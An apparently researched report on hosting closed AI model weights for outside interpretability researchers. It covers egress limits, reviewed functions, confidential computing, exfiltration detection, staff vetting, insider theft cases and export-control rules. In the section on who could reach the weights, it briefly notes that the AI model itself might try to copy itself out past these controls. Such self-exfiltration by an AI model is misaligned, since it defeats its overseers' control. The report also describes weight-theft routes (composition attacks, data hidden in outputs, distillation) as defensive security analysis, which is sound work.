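Text and probes fit easily within either limit. Activations for whole prompts are harder to export, and researchers also have to share the limit. If 50 people divide 50 gigabytes a year equally, each gets one gigabyte, which is half the size of a complete recording of one prompt's activations.

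Researchers could instead process large outputs inside the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend. This works well for probes. A researcher might train one on 10,000 single-token recordings, totaling 200 megabytes, and leave with only the 20-kilobyte probe. Sparse autoencoders benefit less because they are large even when finished.

If results are processed inside, more of the visitors' code has to run near the weights. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run any code they like, as long as total output is strictly limited. This is the most promising of RAND's arrangements for interpretability research because scientists could still invent new methods, but it relies heavily on the output limit.

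### Restricting the code

A host can also refuse to run visitors' code and instead offer a fixed set of functions that its security staff have reviewed. RAND's example for fine-tuning has two functions. One accepts an input and returns the results of the model's last layer, and the other carries gradients back from the last layer to the input. Researchers could use these to search for inputs that make the model fail, but not to see what happens in the middle layers. The host could add functions for that, but each would need its own review.

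Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. RAND points out that a function that returns a single weight per call would eventually reveal the whole model. It also warns that users could extract the weights if they can choose how to measure the model's error. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which a thief combines operations that are each allowed. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is to run only GPU programs that reviewers have checked both separately and in combination, but that would make every new experiment harder to build.

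Reviewing each visitor's program would preserve more freedom but take longer. At SL4, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. If a host applied the same delay to experiments, a scientist who now tries ten versions of an idea in an afternoon, each based on the last result, would need at least ten days. The delay would matter much less to someone running an established test on a new model.

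Reviewing visitors' code would also be a lot of work for the host. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so much other software. The host would have to secure those platforms or build its own versions, and then keep up as researchers' tools changed.

### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory to protect them from the people who run the servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on recent hardware. The model runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and the encryption extends to the GPUs and the links between them. The machine also produces an attestation, a signed report on its hardware and software. A developer could check the report remotely and send the key to the weights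 only if the hardware and software were as expected.

A host needs recent chips for this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 leaves the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both. On the H100, much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. A model that stays loaded and returns only text moves little data this way. Interpretability researchers would probably notice the slowdown more than ordinary users, because experiments that keep copying activations off the GPU move much more data.

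Confidential computing protects the weights from dishonest administrators and intruders on the servers, but not from code running inside the protected area. RAND's conditions for SL4 avoid this problem by allowing only audited and signed code inside and letting out only the model's answers. Those conditions suit a chat service, but a visitor's experiment would have to run either inside, where it could read the weights, or outside, where it would get only what the approved code passed to it. A host therefore needs other defenses against its visitors.

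RAND also requires the protected area to withstand physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that current products are far from meeting this requirement. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their attack, TEE.fail, reads a server's memory traffic and extracts secret keys, including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and a developer who relied on the attestation might then send it the weights.

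SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access to the server, because the attacker must place a small device between the processor and the memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the core of the operating system, and says the attack takes three minutes. A remote visitor couldn't do this alone, but a state might by breaking into the software and bribing a technician. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness, so a host would have to rely on guards and locked server racks.

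Outsiders can't easily look for further flaws in Nvidia's system, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The system's threat model excludes physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which an OC5 operation with someone in the building might attempt.

### Checking results before they leave

The US Census Bureau has long let outsiders use data they can't take away. Approved researchers analyze confidential records in secure rooms, many of them on university campuses, and staff check the results before releasing them. Trusted research environments for health records, like the ones FRIDGE extends, also check what researchers take out. Experience with both suggests that scientists will accept some delay for data they can't get elsewhere.

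It is much weaker evidence that checking would stop a spy. The staff mainly look for accidental disclosures, such as a table showing that a small town has one patient with a rare disease. A trained person can spot that in a page of figures, but nobody can look at the 10,000 numbers in a probe and tell whether some of them contain a piece of the model.

Even ordinary text can carry hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls the server and hides the weights in the model's answers in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In their defense, a separate trusted server repeats the calculation and checks whether the model would have chosen each word. In a test with a model of 30 billion weights, this cut the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. For a one-terabyte model on a busy service, they estimate that the defense would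 lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

The check works because the trusted server can predict almost exactly what an honest model would write. It would suit a host that lets visitors ask the model questions, but it doesn't cover the output of visitors' own programs. Rerunning a visitor's experiment wouldn't expose hidden data, because the program would hide it again. Rounding the results would help a little. Rounding each number in a probe from two bytes to one would halve the room for hidden data, and the probe may work almost as well. The host would still need the egress limit for whatever gets past the reviewers.

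### Bringing researchers to the weights

RAND's remaining arrangement is a secure room whose computers have no connection to any outside network. The host disables the computers' external ports, and guards stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. Researchers can then run any code and look at as much output as they like. This allows work that an egress limit would block, such as training a sparse autoencoder on activations from a billion tokens.

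A room like this depends on how little people can carry out in their heads or on paper. A printed page holds about 3,000 characters, so a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages. But a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so the room is only as secure as the search at the door. RAND expects it to become harder to make sure that nobody is carrying a hidden device.

The room would also inconvenience researchers more than any other arrangement, because they would have to travel to it and work without their own laptops, online manuals or help from colleagues elsewhere. RAND limits this kind of access to 50 people and warns that it is expensive and hard to expand. A host might therefore reserve the room for the few projects that need it and let everyone else work remotely under the egress limit.

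### Rebuilding the model from its answers

Someone who can't take the weights may still be able to approximate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Those answers take up far less space than the weights. A limit of one gigabyte a day, at which a terabyte takes 1,000 days to remove, still lets out about 250 million tokens of text a day. Even a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour could let out more than two million tokens a day.

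Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way usually perform much worse than the originals. But a host might make the copying easier if it also gives out activations or the probability of each possible token, since these reveal more about the model than the text does. To slow distillation, the host has to limit and log the number of prompts as well as the amount of data. RAND recommends watching for unusual numbers of queries, from one user and from all users together. A host with a few dozen known researchers can also compare their prompts with the projects it approved, which a developer with millions of customers can't do.

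The host's copy is a better target for distillation than the developer's own service mainly when the developer has retired the model or never released it, or when researchers have trained the model to stop refusing requests.

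## What does staff vetting catch, and what does it miss?

Limits on what visitors can run and take away depend on the people who operate the machine, because an administrator may be able to turn off the egress limit. Employers usually decide whom to trust with that power by vetting, which means checking a person's background before hiring and sometimes again later.

### Who could reach the weights?

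If a center kept the weights on its ordinary systems, several groups of staff and contractors could get at them:

- System administrators can read anything that isn't encrypted.
- Storage and network staff can copy a disk or a backup, or open a connection that bypasses the egress limit.
- Vendor engineers replace failed drives and GPUs, and some log in remotely to diagnose faults.
- Cleaners and guards may be alone with the machines at night. They don't need technical skill to plug in a device that a foreign service has given them.
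- Graduate students sometimes have administrator rights because they look after their research group's servers.

Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI model itself as a possible insider, since it might try to copy itself out. Background checks can't screen a model, so a host has to rely on technical barriers to stop it.

### How thorough are the checks?

A university usually checks a new employee's identity, right to work and references, and often looks for a criminal record. These checks can expose a false degree or a fraud conviction, but they rarely cover debts or contacts with foreign governments.

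Government vetting goes much further. The US Energy Department issues its own clearances, L and Q, which roughly correspond to Secret and Top Secret elsewhere in the government. People in certain nuclear jobs must also join its Human Reliability Program. Britain's Security Check (SC) covers regular access to Secret material, and its Developed Vetting (DV) covers Top Secret.

| Vetting | What it covers | Who can get it | Waiting time | Rechecks |
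|---|---|---|---|---|
| University hire | Identity, right to work, references; often a criminal record | Anyone the university wants to hire | Usually days or weeks | Rarely any |
| L clearance | A long questionnaire; police, credit and employment records | Sponsored staff, normally US citizens | 197 days for a Secret clearance at a defense contractor | Continuous record checks, replacing a new investigation every ten years |
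| Q clearance | As for L, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know them | Sponsored staff, normally US citizens | 243 days for a Top Secret clearance at a defense contractor | Continuous record checks, replacing a new investigation every five years |
| Human Reliability Program | A Q clearance, plus medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests, and a supervisor's review | People in certain nuclear jobs | Added to the wait for a Q | Every year |
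| UK SC | Criminal, credit and security service records | Sponsored staff, usually with five years' UK residence | Target of 25 days for most cases | Normally every ten years |
| UK DV | As for SC, plus a close look at finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | Sponsored staff, usually with ten years' UK residence | Target of 95 days for most cases | Normally every seven years |

The British figures are targets from recent years, and the vetting agency missed the DV target for long periods in 2021 and 2022. The American figures come from ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances. The Energy Department makes its own L and Q decisions, so its applicants' waits may differ.

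Of the 243 days an American Top Secret clearance takes, the investigation accounts for 97 and the decision that follows for 126. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) gives shorter averages for the whole government in late 2025, 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, but leaves out the slowest 10% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that these averages include a very large number of military recruits, so they are a poor guide for contractors. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

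Such waits are a serious problem for computing centers. If a Top Secret clearance took 243 days, for example, a junior administrator who stayed for 18 months would spend almost half of that time waiting for it.

Many hosts would be unable to get security clearances for their staff. RAND explains in separate work on vetting that an applicant needs a federal agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information. A company's weights are not normally classified, so a university can't obtain clearances just because it holds them. A weapons laboratory has an advantage because many of its staff already have clearances for other work.

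The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff. The provision refers to private companies, so a public university might have to get this help through the model's developer.

Checks that an employer runs without government help can conflict with employment law. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes the rules in California, where most leading AI companies are based. An employer that orders an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist testified to the Senate that such requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because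 the candidate could read the assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the employer only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but a wrongly suspected candidate would have little chance to correct the mistake.

### What do the security levels ask of staff?

At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on every employee and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. Access permissions expire unless someone renews them. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

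At SL4, people with direct access to the weights would be in a program like the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers those who work with nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program is the closest civilian match. RAND also bars third parties from the weights and the protected area around them. This conflicts with how computing centers use vendor engineers, so a host would have to train its own staff to do repairs inside. Even two employees together should need further approval to enter the protected area.

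The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues sorts jobs into five levels by how much damage the person holding them could do. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86," modeled on the questionnaire for US clearances, and at the top two levels vetters also interview the person and their references. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Those at the fourth also give notice of travel, and the custodians of the weights, at the fifth, accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Academics often travel, consult and work with colleagues abroad, so a host would have to sort through many innocent reports.

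The draft calls for rescreening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, while RAND recommends every six months at SL3. Monitoring between screenings would partly compensate for the longer intervals.

Ordinary university vetting falls short even of SL3, because universities don't usually repeat their checks after hiring. A Q clearance provides much better evidence about a person's past, but the center would still need to add expiring permissions and two-person approval itself.

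### What have insiders done?

Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos with a Q clearance, copied nuclear weapons design files from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one and onto portable tapes between 1993 and 1997. Investigators discovered the copying only in 1999, when they suspected him of giving China a warhead design. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information but never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the rest, and the judge apologized to him for the government's treatment of him.

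In this case, vetting did not stop a cleared scientist from moving some of the country's most sensitive files to a less protected network. Suspected spying had led investigators to him, but the government never proved it.

Los Alamos also had a proven spy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the laboratory in 1944 with the British team and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. British security officers had considered his communist past and let him work anyway. Years later, American codebreakers found evidence against him in Soviet messages. He confessed in 1950 and was convicted in a British court. Vetting is far more thorough today, so we can't infer from his case how often it would now miss someone like him. But the physical security at Los Alamos, which was extreme for its time, didn't stop him from passing on what he knew.

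A more recent theft involved AI secrets at a private company. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that from May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, to a personal cloud account. He was still at Google in December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, when he downloaded the material to his own computer. By then he had started a company in China without telling Google. Prosecutors also alleged, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that he had an intern use his badge several times while he was in China to make it appear that he was at the office.

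A background check in 2019 could hardly have revealed thefts that began three years later. Later questions about outside business might have exposed his company, but only if he had answered honestly. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would not have depended on his honesty.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing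 and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

The judge's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft still went on for about a year at a company with far more security staff than a university. An insider working with a foreign service would probably be more careful.

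Cleared staff have also taken secrets from the intelligence agencies themselves. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, had been investigated by the government and given a Top Secret clearance before he copied a large number of NSA documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. He said he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and an appeals court later ruled that one of the programs he revealed was illegal. US prosecutors charged him with espionage offenses, but he remains in Russia.

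Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents in an online chat group, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Superiors had warned him about looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking information, people around the employee had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Colleagues can therefore sometimes catch what a background check misses, if someone acts on their reports.

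These cases can't show how often vetting fails. The public learns about cleared people who betray their employers, but rarely about applicants who were rejected or people who never applied because they expected to fail.

### How well does screening predict betrayal?

Screening works best on verifiable facts, such as a false identity, a criminal record or large unexplained debts. Predicting what a person with a clean record will do is much harder. RAND describes the predictive reliability of integrity tests as unclear, although at least some of them deter misconduct. Polygraphs have similar problems. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow.

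People's circumstances also change after vetting. Research on convicted American spies has found that most began spying after they had access to secrets. A clean record does not protect against coercion either. RAND cites a news report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families.

Even an accurate screen runs into the base-rate problem, which is that a test for something very rare mostly flags people who don't have it. Suppose a center has 1,000 staff, one of whom is a spy. Its screen catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag about 50 innocent people (5% of 999), and it has an 80% chance of flagging the spy as well. A person it flags has only about a 1.6% chance of being the spy:

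0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 49.95) ≈ 0.016

If the center dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 honest employees and still have a 20% chance of keeping the spy. It could investigate them instead, but honest employees might then spend months under suspicion.

The 5% error rate may be too low. The US National Research Council reviewed polygraph screening in 2003, after the Energy Department had begun testing laboratory staff. The review's main example had the same proportion of spies, ten among 10,000 people. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 of the innocent people, or 16%, would also fail.

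Screening is more informative in a small group that a foreign service has targeted. If one of 50 people with access is a spy, the same screen wrongly flags two or three people, and each person flagged has about a 25% chance of being the spy. A host can investigate three or four flagged people without disrupting its work. It therefore makes sense to cut the number of people with access first, then vet the rest as thoroughly as the law allows.

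### Which controls rely less on trust?

After the Snowden leak, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for system administrators and announced plans to cut their number by about 90%. A host could do both from the start. An administrator who needed to repair a machine holding the weights would request access for that job. A second person would check the request and watch the work, and the access would expire after a set time.

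Two-person control can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose 20 people have access and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. If any one of them can copy the weights alone, the chance that the group includes a spy who could do it is about 1 in 50. If copying takes two people, the group must include at least two spies, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,300.

Requiring a second person to approve requests adds less protection than it would if the risks were independent. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one administrator may try to recruit another, or use a colleague's stolen login to approve the request. A busy colleague may also approve requests without reading them. The second person should therefore use a separate device and understand the work well enough to notice an unusual command. It also helps if the two report to different managers, so that one can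 refuse the other without risking their job.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that no one person knows all of it. A host could keep one part of the weights' decryption key and give the other to the developer. Neither institution's staff could then decrypt the stored file alone. The weights would still be exposed in the chips' memory while the model ran, unless confidential computing protected them.

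Logs also need protection, since an administrator who can edit them can hide a theft. For SL4, RAND suggests sending them to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Someone who doesn't work for the administrators should review the logs.

The entrance needs more than a badge reader, because Ding's intern could use Ding's badge. Thiergart and colleagues call for a small space between two locked doors, where each person must prove their identity in more than one way. An escort inside the room makes it harder for a cleaner or engineer to plant a device unnoticed.

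The egress limit is the most valuable of these controls because it can work even when vetting has failed, as long as no one person can change it. If one administrator can raise the limit in software, the host still depends on that administrator's honesty. A hardware limit avoids this, but the host must also stop anyone from replacing the hardware or carrying a drive out of the building. Locked racks, searches at the door and a second person in the room would force a thief to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

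## What do nationality rules add to security, and at what cost?

Besides vetting each person's history, governments use a cruder test, citizenship, to decide who may receive certain technology or enter certain laboratories. This matters to a center like NERSC, which has users in 46 countries, and especially to AI research. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become American citizens. Still, a host that turned away Chinese citizens would probably exclude a sizable part of the field.

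### Exports that never leave the country

*§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It counts as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a researcher born in Iran became a Canadian citizen last year, showing her a controlled file in Texas counts as exporting it to Canada.

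According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule doesn't apply to naturalized U.S. citizens or permanent residents. If a person's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. Otherwise the rule relies on immigration status, which is a rough proxy for loyalty. It covers a student who has lived in Ohio since childhood on temporary visas, but not an engineer who became a citizen last month.

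Whether a deemed export needs a license depends on how BIS classifies the technology and on the person's country. Most technology isn't on the control list and needs no license for most nationalities.

### Why closed weights don't count as open research

Universities can usually ignore these rules because of the fundamental-research exclusion. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes from the regulations any results that researchers intend to publish, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A physics professor can therefore discuss such results with a Chinese student before publication without asking the government.

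Closed weights probably fall outside the fundamental research exclusion for two reasons. First, the developer has decided to keep them proprietary, which brings technology or software back under the regulations. Second, the researchers receive the weights rather than produce them, and the exclusion doesn't cover technology released to people so that they can do fundamental research. Both reasons assume that weights legally count as technology or software, as BIS assumed when it wrote a control for them in 2025. A copy that researchers fine-tuned at the host would be a product of research but would still fall outside the exclusion if nobody intended to publish it.

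Findings about the model, by contrast, can qualify for the exclusion if the researchers are free to publish them. The developer may still check a draft for its own proprietary information, but the exclusion would be at risk if the developer could block a paper for being embarrassing.

Limits on who can join the project may cause the same problem. Berkeley Lab tells its scientists that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. If a host agreed to a developer's request to bar certain nationals, its ordinary results might become controlled information that it would have to keep from other foreign colleagues. BIS makes an exception when the US government funds the research and imposes specific security controls itself. Those results can qualify once the researchers have met the government's conditions and are free to publish. A host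 should therefore get legal advice before writing its own nationality rule.

### The control on weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first US export control specifically for model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations. BIS believed no existing model had reached that threshold but expected some to do so soon. The control exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. It also applied to weights trained abroad if the developer had used certain chips subject to US export rules.

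The rule would have required a license to send covered weights to any country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says BIS would presumptively have approved applications for a list of favored countries and refused the rest. The rule exempted some deemed exports to companies' permanent regular employees, an exemption better suited to a developer's own staff than to a research host's visiting students.

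The control never took practical effect. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, but BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced on May 13 that the Trump administration was rescinding the whole rule. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and companies spent 18 months unsure which parts still applied. A new rule removed the control on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the new rule also removed the provision on weights trained abroad.

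As of December 2026, no standing US export control specifically names model weights. Weights presumably fall into the export regulations' residual category, where items need a license mainly for embargoed countries and for particular users or uses. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June.

The November rule introduced a different control, on advanced chips in data centers that sell large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. That control depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese doctoral student using an American university's machine doesn't appear to trigger it.

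### What the June 2026 directive required

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published in June, describes a US directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. RUSI attributes this wording to the directive, but it matches Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) instead required Anthropic to obtain a license before any export of the models, "including deemed export," to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located."

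The directive was therefore a license requirement that amounted to a ban until Commerce issued a license. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because it referred to deemed exports, and Anthropic said it included the company's own foreign employees. It is less certain whether the directive covered permanent residents. They normally don't count as foreign persons under the export rules, but Anthropic described the directive as covering any foreign national.

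Commerce worried about what users might do with the models, and the published accounts don't mention stolen weights. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter warned of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was minor.

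When Anthropic received the letter on June 12, it had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says it did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

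Whether remote use of a model counts as an export remained unsettled after the order ended. For years BIS had said that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology. A researcher in Paris could therefore send prompts to a model at a Texas center without a license. The June letter treated that kind of access as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, finds that the November rule narrows BIS's older position but does not entirely overturn it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced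 AI Chips* (2026) notes that a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access had not become law by November.

White-box research is in a weaker legal position than ordinary prompting. A visitor whose program can read every weight has arguably received the technology, even without keeping a copy. A host that lets visitors run only reviewed functions and returns only small results could more easily argue that it has released nothing.

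RUSI argues that when officials and companies settle access case by case, allied countries learn that they can lose a model overnight. If an American research center had held a copy of Mythos under the same terms, it would have had to cut off its foreign users that evening, and it could have kept its American users only if it already knew which users were foreign. A British host would have had to cut off nearly all its users, because they would have been foreign persons.

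### Rules at the national laboratories

The Energy Department has its own process for vetting foreign visitors and staff at its laboratories, even for unclassified work. The laboratory records each person in a central database, reviews their citizenship and the subject of their work, and names an employee as host. Visitors from countries on the department's sensitive list face extra checks, which can include a search of intelligence and law enforcement records. Permanent residents also go through this process, although the deemed-export rule exempts them. Since 2019 the department has also barred laboratory staff from talent recruitment programs in which China, Russia, Iran or North Korea pays scientists to work for its institutions or share knowledge with them.

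Congress has gone further for the weapons laboratories. The defense authorization act of December 2024 barred citizens and agents of the same four countries from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia starting in April 2025, unless the department grants a waiver. The ban covers admission to the sites, so it doesn't clearly settle who may use their computers remotely. The GATE Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would extend restrictions to all the national laboratories and add Cuba to the list.

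Such an extension would be a large change. The Senate Intelligence Committee has said that about 40,000 foreign citizens received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Most of these people work on subjects like particle physics and climate, so we can infer little from these figures about how many would seek access to a frontier model.

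Britain screens both the person and the project. Foreign researchers and postgraduate students in sensitive subjects need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before they can get a visa. Officials consider whether the applicant's planned research could help someone build advanced weapons, and a researcher who moves to another sensitive project may need a new certificate. The government advises applicants to allow at least 30 working days. ATAS also takes nationality into account, since it exempts citizens of the European Economic Area, the United States, Japan and several other countries, but Chinese applicants can still be approved.

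Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which vets foreign researchers and their proposed projects, would suit a center hosting AI weights better than a list of banned countries, because the center also has to decide whether a project justifies the access it requires. But British officials designed ATAS around weapons proliferation, so an applicant with a clean record and a plausible project could pass and later copy a model for an intelligence service. ATAS also exempts some nationalities, including Americans and Germans, so a state could avoid the vetting by recruiting one of them.

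### The China Initiative

The China Initiative provides the best evidence on what happens when a government concentrates on one country. The US Justice Department started it in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft committed on behalf of China. Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or grants.

The department never published a complete list of cases. MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021 from court records and the department's web pages. It counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers trade secret theft with no foreign government involved. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then. That share is low partly because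 some defendants were in China and never came to court, so it doesn't measure how often prosecutors lost.

The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. In July 2021 they dropped charges against five visiting researchers they had accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury deadlocked. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, whom they had accused of hiding Chinese affiliations in a grant application. Energy Department officials had told them its form did not require him to disclose these affiliations.

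Other prosecutions ended in convictions. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university. Another jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE, and he received a 20-year sentence.

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He thought this perception was damaging both the department's work and American science. He replaced the initiative with a strategy that covered several hostile states.

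Some members of Congress want to revive the program. The House passed a bill in September 2024 to create a similar program under another name, but the Senate didn't take it up. House appropriators called for a revival in 2025, but neither effort had succeeded by early 2026.

### What it did to scientists

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022, around the time the China Initiative ended. 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country, but 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Of those who had previously won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying.

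Respondents chose whether to take part, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't separate the effects of the initiative from those of the pandemic, anti-Asian harassment and better pay in China. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations listed on published papers and found a steady rise in scientists returning to China, but that rise began before 2018.

A second study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), has a comparison group. It examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to measure the effect of a related campaign, in which the National Institutes of Health investigated researchers' foreign ties from 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive afterward than scientists who had worked with colleagues elsewhere, and the gap was larger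 when the study took citations into account. Worsening relations with China could explain part of the gap, since they would have made those collaborations harder even without the investigations.

The effect may also deter people from coming at all. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, estimate that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enroll in an American doctoral program, and those who did enroll became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. This period began before the initiative, so the study measures the effect of wider political tension rather than of one program.

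Together, the studies provide good evidence that broad suspicion drives scientists away or makes them less productive. But they can't show how many scientists left because of prosecutions or how much theft the prosecutions deterred, and a fair judgment of the policy would need both figures.

### How much does a passport predict?

States press their citizens abroad to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, and a government has power over relatives who remain at home. At a 2023 trial in Brooklyn, prosecutors showed how people acting for China had flown an elderly man to New Jersey to pressure his son into returning. They wanted to bring back a fugitive rather than steal technology, but the same pressure could work on an administrator at a computing center.

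The case of Ji Chaoqun is closer to what a host would face. Ji arrived in Chicago in 2013 to study engineering, and a Chinese intelligence officer assigned him to collect background reports on eight potential recruits, all naturalized Americans born in China or Taiwan. A jury convicted him in 2022. The case supports concerns about students under foreign direction, but it also shows that an intelligence service may be most interested in people whom the deemed-export rule exempts.

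Foreign intelligence services also recruit people who have no family ties to the country they spy for, such as Aldrich Ames and several Americans who spied for China. If a host barred one nationality, a determined state would have a reason to recruit someone of another.

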